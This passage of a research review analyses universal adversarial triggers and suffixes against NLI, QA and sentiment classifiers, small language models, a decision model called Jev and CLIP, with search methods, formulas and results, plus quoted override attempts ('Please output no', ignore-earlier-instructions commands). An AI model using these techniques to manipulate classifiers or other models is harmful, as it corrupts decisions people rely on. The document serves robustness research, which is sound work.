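The third task was SQuAD, in which a model answers a question by marking a phrase in a paragraph. The attackers put a short string containing the answer they wanted in front of the paragraph. For "why" questions, that answer was "to kill american people", surrounded by words such as "why", "how" and "because". The model they built the attack on gave exactly this answer to 31.6% of the 155 "why" questions. It did so for only 0.6% when the string was the target phrase alone, so the attack depended on the surrounding words. The paper's headline figure of 72% comes from a different model, which used ELMo, and from a trigger the attackers had shortened by testing deletions on that model.

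Some triggers transferred well to other models. The search on SNLI used two models, but a third model lost slightly more accuracy on entailment pairs than either of them. Transfer was less consistent on SQuAD, where the trigger for "who" questions worked 48.3% of the time on its original target and 4.2% of the time on the ELMo model.

These results are only weak evidence about broad pretraining, because most of the models had little of it. The word2vec and GloVe embeddings were trained on large general text collections, but the rest of each network learned only from the task's own examples. The ELMo versions had more pretraining, since the standard ELMo is a language model pretrained on about a billion words of news. GPT-2, pretrained on 40 gigabytes of web text, was the only target that was itself a general language model. The trigger against it produced racist text, which is a serious failure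 but not an error on a task with a checkable right answer.

### Shortcuts in the task data

Wallace and colleagues concluded that one word could ruin a model's accuracy on SNLI mostly because of how people had written the dataset. Crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Many fell into habits. For a false sentence, they often wrote that nobody was there or that everyone was asleep, and for a true one they replaced "dog" with "animal". In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It labeled 67% of SNLI correctly, while always choosing the most common label would score 34%.

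They measured how strongly a word signals a label with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

This is zero if the word is equally common under every label. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced*, counted 1,784 uses of "nobody is" in the training hypotheses, all of them in contradictions. Each label covers about a third of the data, so the ratio in the brackets is about 1 ÷ ⅓, or 3, its maximum.

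Wallace and colleagues found that "nobody" is the word in SNLI most strongly associated with the contradiction label, and that most of their other triggers also rank near the top for the label they produce. They then skipped the search and picked high-ranking words using only word counts from the dataset. Adding "no", "tv" or "naked" to entailment hypotheses cut one model's accuracy to between 1% and 4%.

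The same words also turn up when the attacker has only the model and no real examples. In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) first generated artificial inputs that a classifier assigned to each label with high confidence, then used those inputs to search for triggers. On SNLI, the method again found "nobody". It worked about as well when the artificial inputs contained only hypotheses, so the models had evidently learned to judge the hypothesis without the premise.

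Word counts explain much less on SQuAD. Triggers made from the words most typical of text near real answers did only slightly better than the target phrase alone. But when Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, the original triggers worked on 96% of "why" questions and on every "who", "when" and "where" question. The models relied heavily on finding a phrase of the right type, such as a name for "who", which is a less obvious shortcut than relying on a telltale word.

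Rare words may partly explain why triggers work on sentiment classifiers. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) reports that the words in "zoning tapping fiennes" appear an average of 14 times in the training data, compared with 6,700 for the words in ordinary inputs. A classifier that has seen a word in only a few reviews can easily learn a chance association between that word and negative reviews.

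### Triggers that change the right answer

A serious problem with the SNLI results is that adding a trigger word may change the correct label. "Nobody an animal is outside" is ungrammatical, but a reader may well take it as a denial, in which case "contradiction" is correct. "Neutral" is also defensible when the trigger is "championship", because a photo of running dogs doesn't show that they are championship dogs. Wallace and colleagues report no check of how people would label the altered pairs. The fall to 0.55% is therefore an upper limit on the damage, which could be much smaller.

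In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) tested triggers on fact checking, where a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. They attacked RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on books, news and web pages, after fine-tuning it for the task. They measured performance by F1, a score that falls with missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect model. Triggers meant to turn "supports" into "refutes" cut F1 on supported claims from 0.938 to 0.060. But many of the strongest triggers were words such as "nothing" and "nobody", which changed the claim's meaning so that the model's new answer was correct.

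They then changed the search to also keep the altered claim close in meaning to the original, as judged by a second model. F1 on supported claims now fell only to 0.702. Averaged over all the kinds of error they tried to cause, F1 fell from 0.866 to 0.763, compared with 0.602 for the unrestricted triggers. Changes of meaning probably caused much of the original drop, but the classifier still had a real weakness. Even the smaller drop may be slightly overstated, because software rather than people judged the similarity.

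The objection is weaker for SQuAD, where the paragraph still contains the true answer, and for the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes", which has no bearing on whether a film is good.

### Triggers that read like English

People and filters can easily detect a string of random-looking words, so several groups tried to make triggers more natural. Song and colleagues used a text generator that turns a list of random numbers into a phrase. Their search adjusted the numbers instead of swapping words, and kept them close to their starting values so that the phrase stayed fluent. They ran the search from 256 starting lists and chose the final trigger by balancing low classifier accuracy against the phrase's probability under GPT-2.

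One of the new triggers, "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.00% to 26.95%. A trigger of the same length from the older search cut it to 15.51%, so the more fluent trigger was somewhat less effective. People judged 44% of the texts with the new triggers to be natural, compared with 23% for the older triggers and 83% for real text.

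Song and colleagues' SNLI results are harder to interpret. Putting "some black women taking the photo last month" in front of the hypothesis cut accuracy on entailment pairs to zero. But the phrase adds a claim that the premise usually doesn't support, so the models were often right to stop predicting "entailment". The study asked people whether the text looked natural but didn't ask them for the correct label.

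*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) went further in the wrong direction by allowing sentiment words in its triggers. It kept the older search but restricted triggers to common grammatical patterns, such as adverb, adjective, noun, and penalised phrases to which GPT-2 assigned low probability. The best trigger against positive reviews was "irredeemably disgusting garbage", which reduced accuracy from 91% to 4%. A review that opens this way is mixed at best, so a classifier that labels it negative may be right. Even "bad bad bad" reduced accuracy to 38%.

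To defend the classifier, they generated new triggers after each round of training, added them to training reviews with the original labels, and trained it again. Accuracy under attack rose from 0.12 to 0.48 according to the abstract, or from 0.03 to 0.49 according to the detailed results. Accuracy on ordinary reviews did not fall. They conclude that the weakness came from the dataset rather than the model. The classifier may instead have learned to discount the first few words of a review, where the triggers always appeared, which would not help against triggers placed in the middle.

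### Triggers found on a pretrained model

All these attackers had a particular task in mind. In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) asked whether someone could find triggers using only a pretrained model, without knowing what it would later be used for. Their target was again RoBERTa, which learns in pretraining to fill in missing words. Developers can turn it into a classifier by adding a template such as "It was ___." to a film review and training the model to fill the blank with "good" or "bad". This prompt-based fine-tuning needs very few examples because it is similar to pretraining. Xu and colleagues used 16 per class for most tasks and 64 for two harder ones.

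The researchers blanked out words in ordinary Wikipedia sentences and used Wallace and colleagues' search to find triggers that made RoBERTa less likely to restore those words. The search used no film reviews and no classifier. The researchers then tested the triggers on classifiers for six tasks, including sentiment, news topics, fake news and hate speech.

| Classifier | Success rate of triggers | Success rate of random words |
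|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, prompt-based fine-tuning | 49.9% | 17.7% |
| BERT, prompt-based fine-tuning, with triggers found on RoBERTa | 41.3% | Not reported |
| RoBERTa, conventional fine-tuning | 9.3% | 7.0% |

The rates are averages over the six tasks for five-token triggers (a token is a word or part of one). An attack counted as a success if any of three triggers worked, which inflates the rates, but random words were scored the same way. In the last row, the developers trained the whole network along with a new output layer, and Xu and colleagues adapted the search for this setup.

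The triggers looked like scraps of web pages: "Videos Loading Replay", "Email Cancel Send" and "Code Videos Replay". Xu and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa learned misleading associations from menus and code left in its pretraining text. This is plausible, but they did not test it by pretraining a model on cleaner text. Unlike "nobody" in SNLI, "Videos Loading Replay" has no bearing on whether a news story is fake, so the correct answer clearly stays the same.

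A simple filter that deletes any word whose removal makes the text more probable according to GPT-2 removed much of the effect. On film reviews, it cut the success rate of one set of triggers from 62.6% to 14.4% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.5 points. In *LinkPrompt*, Xu and Wang (2024) then added a term to the search that rewards triggers whose words follow naturally from one another. The filter was generally worse at catching the resulting phrases, such as "Related Articles Sega Console Controller", although Xu and Wang acknowledge that people still found them unnatural. With the best setting for each task, the success rate was above 70% on all six tasks.

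Xu and Wang also added some of these triggers to inputs for GPT-3.5, a much larger chatbot model, without fine-tuning it. The attack's success rate ranged from 24% on film reviews to 64% on fake news. The higher figure means little because GPT-3.5 was already close to guessing on fake news, with only 55% of items right before the attack. They report no comparison with random words for this model.

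### Fine-tuning or pretraining?

The failures on SNLI point to narrow fine-tuning as the cause. The triggers came from patterns in that one dataset, and repairing the dataset helps. Román Jaimes fine-tuned ELECTRA, a small pretrained model, on SNLI and tested it on pairs of examples that shared a hypothesis but had slightly different premises, which changed the correct answer. The model got both examples right in 63.5% of pairs. After further training on similar pairs, this rose to 81.0%, with no change to the pretraining.

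Pretraining didn't prevent the problem. A pretrained model has seen "nobody" in many true sentences, but fine-tuning on a dataset where the word always signals a contradiction can still teach it the shortcut. The SNLI model with ELMo was no more robust on entailment pairs than the models with only word embeddings.

The sentiment results are less clear. Song and colleagues found their triggers on a classifier without BERT's pretraining, but the triggers also cut the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones. Both classifiers had learned from the same reviews, which suggests that they shared a weakness that came from the data. But the triggers also worked on a classifier trained on a different set of film reviews, so they did not depend entirely on the quirks of one set. Some may have worked because they sound gloomy or cheerful.

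Xu and colleagues' triggers are the best evidence here of a weakness from pretraining, because the search used only the pretrained model. If their explanation is right, the breadth of the data was part of the cause, since a smaller, cleaner collection would have contained fewer scraps of web pages. But they had no comparable model with narrow pretraining, so the results don't show that broad pretraining made RoBERTa more fragile overall. Training on more task examples weakened the triggers, and conventional fine-tuning left them barely better than random words. Narrow training therefore reduced the weakness, at least against an attacker who never sees the finished classifier. Atanasova and colleagues searched directly on their fine-tuned RoBERTa and still found triggers that worked.

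## Can one short suffix make a general language model fail at many tasks?

When a trigger breaks a fine-tuned classifier, the weakness may come from the narrow fine-tuning, as it did with "nobody" on SNLI. A general language model is a cleaner test of broad pretraining, because it does every task with the same weights and only the prompt determines the task. To classify a film review, a developer can give the model the review, a question about it and the words "The answer is:", then compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. If one suffix causes errors on film reviews, paraphrases and questions about physics, it must exploit something these tasks share.

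However, the tasks may share only something shallow, such as ending with the same choice between two words. A suffix that makes one of those words more likely would then hurt performance on every task, even if the model understood each text as well as before. Two research groups have looked for such suffixes, and in both cases there is reason to think the suffix affects the model's choice of answer more than its reading of the text.

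### Building a suffix from a table of scores

Soor, Ghosh and Sur (2025), in *Universal Adversarial Suffixes Using Calibrated Gumbel–Softmax Relaxation*, looked for suffixes of 4, 6 or 10 tokens that would make small language models worse at five tasks at once. Wallace and colleagues' search swapped one whole word at a time. Soor and colleagues instead keep a table of scores, W, with a row for each position in the suffix and a column for each token in the vocabulary, and turn each row into probabilities:

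P(k,v) = exp[(W(k,v) + g(k,v)) / τ] / Σᵤ exp[(W(k,u) + g(k,u)) / τ]

Here k is the position, v is the token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The number g is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, drawn again at every step so that the search also tries tokens that don't currently have the highest score. The temperature τ controls how strongly the highest score dominates. At each position, the model receives an average of all the tokens' embeddings, weighted by these probabilities. This average changes smoothly with the scores, so the attacker can compute a gradient and adjust the whole table at once while keeping the model's weights fixed.

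Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position, with scores of 2 and 1. Without noise, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of 73% and 27%, and the model receives a blend of their embeddings in those proportions. Real text can't contain such a blend, so at the end the attacker keeps only the highest-scoring token at each position. Lowering the temperature during training makes the blend more like a single token, but Soor and colleagues lowered it only from 1.0 to 0.9, which would raise the 73% to 75%. Unless the scores moved far apart during training, the final suffixes may be weaker than the blends.

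The search tries to make the right answer unlikely. An answer can have several spellings, such as "yes", "Yes." and "YES", and a model may favour some of them before it has seen any question. Soor and colleagues therefore divide the probability of each spelling by its probability after an empty prompt, which contains only "The answer is:". The search maximises

loss = −log Σₛ [ p(s | input and suffix) / p(s | empty prompt) ]

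where the sum covers the spellings s of the right answer. For example, a model might give "yes" a probability of 60% after the empty prompt and 90% after a real question. The ratio is 1.5 and the loss is −0.41. If a suffix cuts the 90% to 30%, the ratio falls to 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.69.

The paper presents this calibration as a way to remove a model's bias toward particular labels, but it does less than that. The empty prompt does not contain the suffix, so the number used for division is the same for every suffix. If each answer had one spelling, the division would only add a constant to the loss, and the search would choose the same suffix without the calibration. With several spellings, the division only changes how much each one counts. The loss does not prevent a suffix from succeeding by pushing the model toward "no" on a task where most of the right answers are "yes".

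A mask excludes the label words, so the suffix cannot simply contain the wrong answer. It also excludes non-English characters and control symbols. The resulting suffixes are strings of unrelated words and fragments of code. They are unlikely to change a person's answer, although one includes the word "fraud", which might slightly affect how someone reads a film review.

### Results on three small models

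Soor and colleagues found their suffixes on Qwen2-1.5B, then tested them on that model, Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama-1.1B. The tasks were judging film reviews (SST-2), inference (RTE), recognising paraphrases (MRPC), answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and choosing the better of two ways to do something physical (PIQA). Each task has two possible answers. The table gives the percentage accuracy before the attack, with the change caused by a four-token suffix in brackets, for prompts with no solved examples and prompts with four.

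| Task | Qwen2, none | Qwen2, four | Phi-1.5, none | Phi-1.5, four | TinyLlama, none | TinyLlama, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91 (−17.2) | 76 (−29.8) | 71 (−28.9) | 73 (−23.8) | 45 (−2.3) | 86 (−7.1) |
| RTE | 83 (−5.5) | 83 (−17.9) | 57 (−14.1) | 53 (−3.6) | 57 (−9.4) | 52 (−5.2) |
| MRPC | 77 (−28.1) | 79 (−37.3) | 73 (−45.3) | 69 (0.0) | 73 (−40.6) | 69 (−38.5) |
| BoolQ | 74 (−16.4) | 68 (−29.8) | 69 (−0.8) | 71 (−7.9) | 49 (−14.1) | 41 (−7.1) |
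| PIQA | 64 (−6.3) | 65 (−8.3) | 48 (−0.8) | 48 (−0.8) | 55 (−3.1) | 48 (−2.8) |

Qwen2 provides the best evidence because it could do most of the tasks before the attack. With no examples in the prompt, the suffix reversed at least 7% of its correct answers on RTE and more than a third on MRPC. Longer suffixes generally did less damage in this setting, although a search with more tokens to adjust should be able to do at least as well. The search therefore probably missed the best suffixes, and Qwen2 may be more vulnerable than these results suggest.

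It is hard to tell from the paper's results whether solved examples help or hurt a model under attack. The paper concludes that they partly protect it, but across five tasks and three suffix lengths, Qwen2's loss was larger with four examples in 14 of 15 cases. Some of these figures also look wrong. With four examples, Qwen2 and TinyLlama each have identical losses on SST-2 and BoolQ at every suffix length, so one task's results may have overwritten the other's.

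### Lost ability or a different guess?

The largest loss in the table, Phi-1.5's 45.3-point drop on MRPC, probably reflects a switch from always answering "yes" to always answering "no" rather than a loss of ability. All the changes for prompts without examples are whole multiples of 1/128, which suggests that Soor and colleagues scored each attack on 128 questions per task. If 93 of the 128 MRPC pairs were paraphrases, always answering "yes" would score 73% and always answering "no" would score 27%, a difference of 45.3 points before rounding. Phi-1.5 lost exactly that amount with suffixes of all three lengths.

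The most likely explanation is that Phi-1.5 labeled every pair a paraphrase before the attack and none after it. TinyLlama also started at 73% and may have labeled every pair a paraphrase too. Phi-1.5's drop on RTE from 57% to 43% at all three lengths fits the same pattern. The suffix changed Phi-1.5's answers, but there is little evidence that the model could do either task before the attack.

This also casts doubt on an apparent case of robustness. With four examples, Phi-1.5 lost no accuracy on MRPC, and the paper describes the task as becoming resistant. But a model that kept giving every pair the same answer would also lose no accuracy. On PIQA, Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama already scored close to chance before the attack, so they had almost no accuracy to lose.

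The paper's accuracy figures are safer evidence than its second measure, confidence, which it interprets inconsistently. Confidence compares the probability of the right answer after the full prompt with its probability after the empty one, so a successful attack should lower it. One part of the paper says so, but another treats an increase as the sign of a stronger attack. For Qwen2 with no examples, confidence rose in 14 of 15 cases while accuracy fell. Either the paper reports the sign backwards, or the suffixes failed at the goal they were trained for and lowered accuracy as a side effect.

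Soor and colleagues report no test with random tokens, but their comparison with Wallace and colleagues' search provides some of the evidence such a test would. With no examples in the prompt, a four-token suffix from the older search lowered accuracy by at most 3 points in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The exception was TinyLlama on BoolQ, where accuracy fell by 12 points. So the strangeness of four tokens before the answer is not enough to ruin accuracy. A companion paper casts doubt on another possible interpretation, that general models resist the older attack.

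### Finding suffixes by trial and reward

*Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Calibrated Reward* (2025) uses the same models and tasks but a different search method. The search draws suffixes at random from a table of token probabilities, rewards those that make the right answer less likely, and adjusts the table so that rewarded tokens come up more often. It uses the model's probabilities but not its gradients, so the attacker does not need access to the model's internals.

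With a four-token suffix and no examples, the method cut Qwen2's accuracy by 46 points on MRPC and 22 on RTE, far more than the first method did, though it was slightly weaker on the other three tasks. The older trigger search also did much better in this paper than in the first, lowering Qwen2's accuracy by 7 to 21 points, depending on the task, rather than 0 to 3. Both papers used the same model, tasks and suffix length, so how the researchers ran the older search must matter a great deal, and we can't conclude much about Qwen2 from that search's failure in the first paper.

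These results also show signs of constant guessing. Phi-1.5 lost 46 points on MRPC with every suffix found on Qwen2 or on Phi-1.5 itself. TinyLlama's accuracy on BoolQ rose in five of nine tests, once by 15 points. A suffix that pushes a guessing model toward one answer will raise accuracy where that answer is often correct and lower it where it is rarely correct.

Both papers show that a short suffix can lower a small general model's accuracy on several tasks, and that suffixes found on one model often change other models' answers. But the models are tiny by current standards. Both papers also trained their suffixes on all five tasks, and tested them on new models but not on new tasks.

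### A search that uses only Jev's answers

*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) tested transfer to new tasks on a much stronger model, Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. A developer writes a question in one field and puts the document to judge in another, and Jev returns a probability for each possible answer instead of text. The attacker in the paper is an outsider who can add text to the end of the document but can't change the question.

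The first attacks used the sort of commands that often work on chatbots. Jev was given emails and asked whether each one mentioned a machine-learning course. The commands included "Please output no", instructions to ignore everything earlier, and a forged copy of Jev's own answer. None changed a correct answer in 10,240 paired tests. These tests are not fully independent, because they reuse a much smaller number of emails with different questions, commands and repeats. But five such commands also failed on all 264 documents from nine other datasets.

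These texts were all fixed in advance. Liu and colleagues then built an adaptive attack, using an evolutionary search that needs no second language model. The search starts from a short hand-written phrase and makes 64 new versions at a time by substituting, inserting, deleting or moving words. Most of the new words come from a list of about 110, such as "topic", "answer" and "probability". The search adds each version to ten training documents, queries Jev on them, and averages the probability of the wrong answer. It keeps the 16 versions with the highest averages, makes new ones from those, and repeats. It stops once a version's average passes 50% and further queries confirm the result, or after 5,000 versions.

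Jev's answers were essential to the search. In a side experiment on three emails, random edits made without looking at the answers never raised the probability of the wrong answer above 7%.

Each of the nine datasets had its own yes-or-no question, such as whether a news story is about sports or whether a patent is about chemistry or metallurgy. Liu and colleagues attacked only documents for which "yes" was correct and Jev gave it a probability of at least 80%. They then added each dataset's suffix to documents not used in the search and asked Jev about each one ten times. **One suffix per dataset changed the majority answer from "yes" to "no" on 114 of the 264 documents (43%)**, while a neutral note in the same place changed none.

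The share ranged from 10% on news stories and scientific abstracts to 67% on patents. Longer searches might have raised it, since seven of the nine stopped as soon as the average passed 50% and the other two ran out of candidates. The nine searches cost about $27 in total.

Liu and colleagues also searched for a separate suffix for each of 180 documents and succeeded on only 58 (32%). The universal search could use up to 25 times as many queries, so this result doesn't mean that a universal suffix is easier to find.

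Every change was from a correct "yes" to "no", so the experiments don't show whether the suffix disrupts Jev's judgment or simply makes "no" more likely. If it only makes "no" more likely, it wouldn't reduce accuracy on documents whose correct answer is "no". If half the documents in a test set were of that kind, an attack success rate of 43% on the other half would lower overall accuracy by about 22 percentage points.

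### Does the right answer stay the same?

Liu and colleagues protected the correct label by banning words that name the subject of the question from each suffix. For the sports question, the banned words included "sport", "team" and "league". The suffix therefore can't add or remove a mention of the subject. A story about a football match, for example, is still about sports when a dozen words such as "topic" and "classification" follow it. The triggers on SNLI had a much weaker safeguard. Liu and colleagues also left film reviews out of their totals, because almost any added words can alter the sentiment of a review.

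The rule is weakest on TREC, a collection of single questions averaging 15 tokens. Jev had to judge whether "this question" asks about a person, but the suffix is also worded like a question and is nearly as long as the original, so a reader could reasonably wonder which one is meant. Excluding TREC makes little difference, since the suffixes still changed 97 of the other 234 answers (41%).

### Transfer from one task to another

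Liu and colleagues next added each suffix to 20 documents from each of the other eight datasets, without further search. Since each dataset had its own question, this tested every suffix on new tasks as well as new documents. Across the 72 combinations of suffix and dataset, the suffixes changed an average of 18% of the answers.

The results varied widely around the average. In 51 of the 72 combinations, the suffix changed fewer than 20% of the answers. The best suffix, which came from full scientific papers and a question about computer science, changed 90% to 100% of the answers on five other datasets and 45% on a sixth, a set of human-rights court decisions. The other eight suffixes averaged at most about 13%. However, an attacker needs only one effective suffix, and can find it on a task of their own before using it elsewhere.

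Strangely, the best suffix changed only 50% of the answers on its own dataset. The stopping rule may be part of the reason. The search ended as soon as the suffix could change the answer for the average long paper, and a suffix that strong may be more than strong enough for shorter texts. But text length can't fully explain the result, because in a separate test on emails, suffixes found on long emails changed 74% of the answers for other long emails and only 12% for short, easy ones.

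Jev's tasks share one set of weights, so an attack on those weights can make all of them fail, and an attacker who can query one task can learn something about the others. Classifiers with separate weights for each task avoid this risk, though each may be easier to break on its own task. Liu and colleagues did not test whether they are.

### Wording that looks like a label

Most of the strongest suffixes mix question-like wording about whether the negative answer is accurate with stray words and punctuation, and none are commands. To find out why these suffixes work, Liu and colleagues altered them and, separately, added a warning to the developer's question telling Jev to treat the document as untrusted and ignore any request in it to output a particular label.

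| Change | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| None (repeat of the original test) | 46% |
| Suffix words shuffled | 0% |
| Negative word deleted | 0% |
| Negative word replaced by its opposite | 3% |
| The word "question" deleted | 4% |
| Warning added to the developer's question | 59% |

The effect seems to depend on particular words in a particular order, but the fall to almost zero exaggerates how fragile the suffixes are. With the original suffixes, the average probability of "no" was between 36% and 55% on every dataset, so many answers had changed only by a narrow margin. A variant could keep most of the effect on that probability and still change very few answers.

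The warning is a more informative test, because telling Jev not to follow the suffix should have reduced the number of changed answers if Jev were following it as an instruction. The number fell from 42 to 7 on four of the datasets, but rose from 80 to 148 out of 150 on the other five, whose suffixes all kept the full question-like phrase.

Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to words that the warning shares with the suffixes, such as "question" and "label". On three of these datasets, deleting "question" from the suffixes made them useless under the plain instruction. With the warning, the shortened suffixes changed 76 of 90 answers, apparently because the warning supplied the missing word.

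The suffixes' effect also depended on the form of the answer. Jev can judge whether a statement is true or choose between named options, and each request asked for both. The five suffixes with the full phrase never changed the choice between "yes" and "no", even when they reversed the true-or-false judgment on the same document. On two of these datasets, a new search that targeted the choice found suffixes that changed 22 of 60 choices but only 2 of 60 true-or-false judgments. If Jev had been obeying the suffixes as commands, they should have affected both answers.

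Liu and colleagues conclude that Jev treats label-like wording at the end of a document as evidence about the statement it is judging. This explains those five suffixes well. The other four lost most of their effect when the developer added the warning, and they also changed some of the choices, so Jev may be reading them partly as instructions or claims.

The weakness is easy to describe, but a person can't exploit it as readily as Pelrine exploited the ring in Go. The hand-written phrase that started the searches changed none of the 264 answers until the search had tuned it. The result is therefore only weak evidence against the limited version of the breadth hypothesis, in which broad training removes only blind spots for unfamiliar situations.

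### Did Jev have broad pretraining?

Liu and colleagues' results count against the breadth hypothesis only if Jev learned from broad data, and TypeSafe has published little about its training. In the launch post, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), describes a new architecture and a method called Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. The method aims for answers given a probability of 80% to be right about 80% of the time, according to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it a post-training method that TypeSafe has not fully published. A chart on TypeSafe AI's home page places the method beside those that turn pretrained models into chatbots and reasoning models, which suggests that Jev also began as a pretrained language model.

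Outsiders disagree about Jev's design. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes it as an encoder, a network that reads the whole input in both directions. *Bongard* (2026) reports an inference from Jev's behaviour that it is a decoder, the left-to-right type of network used in most chatbots.

Jev's abilities are better evidence of how broadly it was trained. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) tested it on 37 datasets covering more than 200 language varieties, without training it on any of them. It identified the language of a text 99.6% of the time, answered 97.7% of a set of hard science questions correctly, and beat Qwen3.8-27B, a general model with about 28 billion parameters, on 27 of the datasets. Some of the test questions may have been in its training data, which are not public. Even so, a model could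 hardly learn so much from a narrow collection of decisions, so Jev almost certainly had broad pretraining.

If the attack worked, it is a counterexample to the strong version of the hypothesis, that broad training removes adversarial failures. The suffixes don't change the right answer, yet they make Jev fail on documents that it otherwise classifies correctly and with confidence. Testing the comparative version, that broad models are harder to attack than narrow ones, requires a comparison with narrow models. An easy first step would be to fine-tune a classifier for each of the nine questions and attack it with the same search and the same number of queries.

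It is less clear which stage of training caused the weakness. Five of the suffixes affected one form of answer and not the other, although both answers depended on the same document. The later training, in which Jev learned to give answers in these forms, is therefore a more likely cause than the pretraining that taught it to read. TypeSafe could check this by running the same suffixes on the pretrained model.

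## How do small image changes defeat CLIP and the models built on it?

It was unclear whether Jev's weakness came from broad pretraining or from the training that followed. The source is easier to identify in CLIP, because people often use it without further training. An attacker who has CLIP's weights can cut its accuracy from over 60% to almost nothing by changing each pixel value by a few steps on a 0-to-255 scale.

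### How CLIP matches pictures with captions

CLIP's two networks, the image encoder f and the text encoder g, turn a picture x and a caption t into lists of numbers of the same length, f(x) and g(t). CLIP compares the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

In training, CLIP takes a batch of pictures with their captions and compares every picture with every caption. Leaving out an averaging factor, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, give the loss for picture j as

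loss(j) = −log [ exp(s(j,j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(j,k)/τ) ]

Here s(j,k) is the similarity between picture j and caption k, and the sum covers all the captions in the batch. The temperature τ, which also changes during training, controls how much a small difference in similarity affects the loss. CLIP adds the same loss with the roles reversed, so that each caption is also matched to its picture. The loss is low when a picture is closer to its own caption than to any other. Anything in the picture that helps to tell captions apart lowers the loss, including printed words and textures too faint for people to see.

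In zero-shot classification, where each class i has its own caption tᵢ, the probability of class i is

p(i) = exp[cos(f(x), g(tᵢ))/T] / Σⱼ exp[cos(f(x), g(tⱼ))/T]

and CLIP chooses the class with the highest value. Su and Balogh give 0.01 as the usual value of T. Suppose a picture has a similarity of 0.25 with the fox caption and 0.22 with a dog caption (invented figures). Dividing by 0.01 turns the gap of 0.03 into 3, so "fox" is e³, or about 20, times as likely as "dog". CLIP looks confident, but the attacker only has to close a gap of 0.03.

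### Why tiny changes add up

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. Suppose a much simpler model than CLIP multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for "fox". The weights are 0.01 in size on average, some positive and some negative. If an attacker moves every value by 1/255 of the brightness range, always in the direction that lowers the score, the total change is

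150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the score is the logarithm of the odds, this is enough to take the model from 95% sure of "fox" to 5%. If the directions were random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only about 0.015, assuming all the weights were the same size.

CLIP's score is not a simple weighted sum, but over very small distances it behaves much like one, with the gradient in place of the weights. Projected gradient descent, the attack outlined in the first section, therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

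xₜ = clip[ xₜ₋₁ + γ · sign(∇L(xₜ₋₁)) ]

Here L is −log of the probability of the correct class, γ is the step size, and ∇L is the gradient, which has one number for each brightness value. The attacker uses only the sign of each number because the limit applies to each brightness value separately, so even a value with a tiny gradient is worth moving by a full step. The "clip" operation, which is unrelated to the CLIP model, enforces the limit.

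For example, a pixel value might start at 120, with a limit of 4/255 and steps of 1/255. If its gradient stays positive, the value rises to 124 in four steps and stays there. If the gradient later turns negative because changes elsewhere in the image have altered the pixel's effect, the next step lowers the value to 123.

### CLIP's accuracy under attack

Su and Balogh measured CLIP's accuracy before and after ten steps of this attack, as did *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) and *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 are versions of CLIP's image encoder, and ViT-L/14 is the largest of the three.

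| Source | Encoder | Test pictures | Limit | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and Balogh | ViT-B/32 | 13 datasets | 4/255 | 62.6% | 0.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 1/255 | 62.1% | 1.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | 1/255 | 73.9% | 2.5% |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 16 datasets | 1/255 | 63.6% | 1.0% |

A limit of 1/255 allows only the smallest change that an ordinary digital picture can store. Under attack at a limit of 4/255, CLIP was right 0.4% of the time on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, far below the 10% expected from random guessing.

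CLIP probably still gets a few answers right at 1/255 because the attack is weak. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (Naghavian and Tavassolipour, 2025) reports that 100 steps of projected gradient descent left CLIP with 5.1% accuracy over 15 datasets, while AutoAttack left it with 0.1%. AutoAttack combines four attacks, one of which works without gradients (*Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, 2026).

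The attacker doesn't need to know the right answer. Su and Balogh also tried an attack that doesn't use the captions. It changes the image so that the list of numbers the model uses to represent it moves as far as possible from its original value. On six datasets, accuracy fell from about 61% to 10%.

These results refute the strong version of the breadth hypothesis, that broad training removes adversarial failures. The image changes don't alter the correct answer, and fine-tuning can't explain the failures because there was none. Whether the results also count against the comparative version depends on how well narrowly trained image models do, which a later section covers.

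### One pattern that works on many models

All of these attacks need the target's weights and a new calculation for every image. X-Transfer, an attack by Huang and colleagues, needs neither and produces one universal perturbation with a limit of 12/255.

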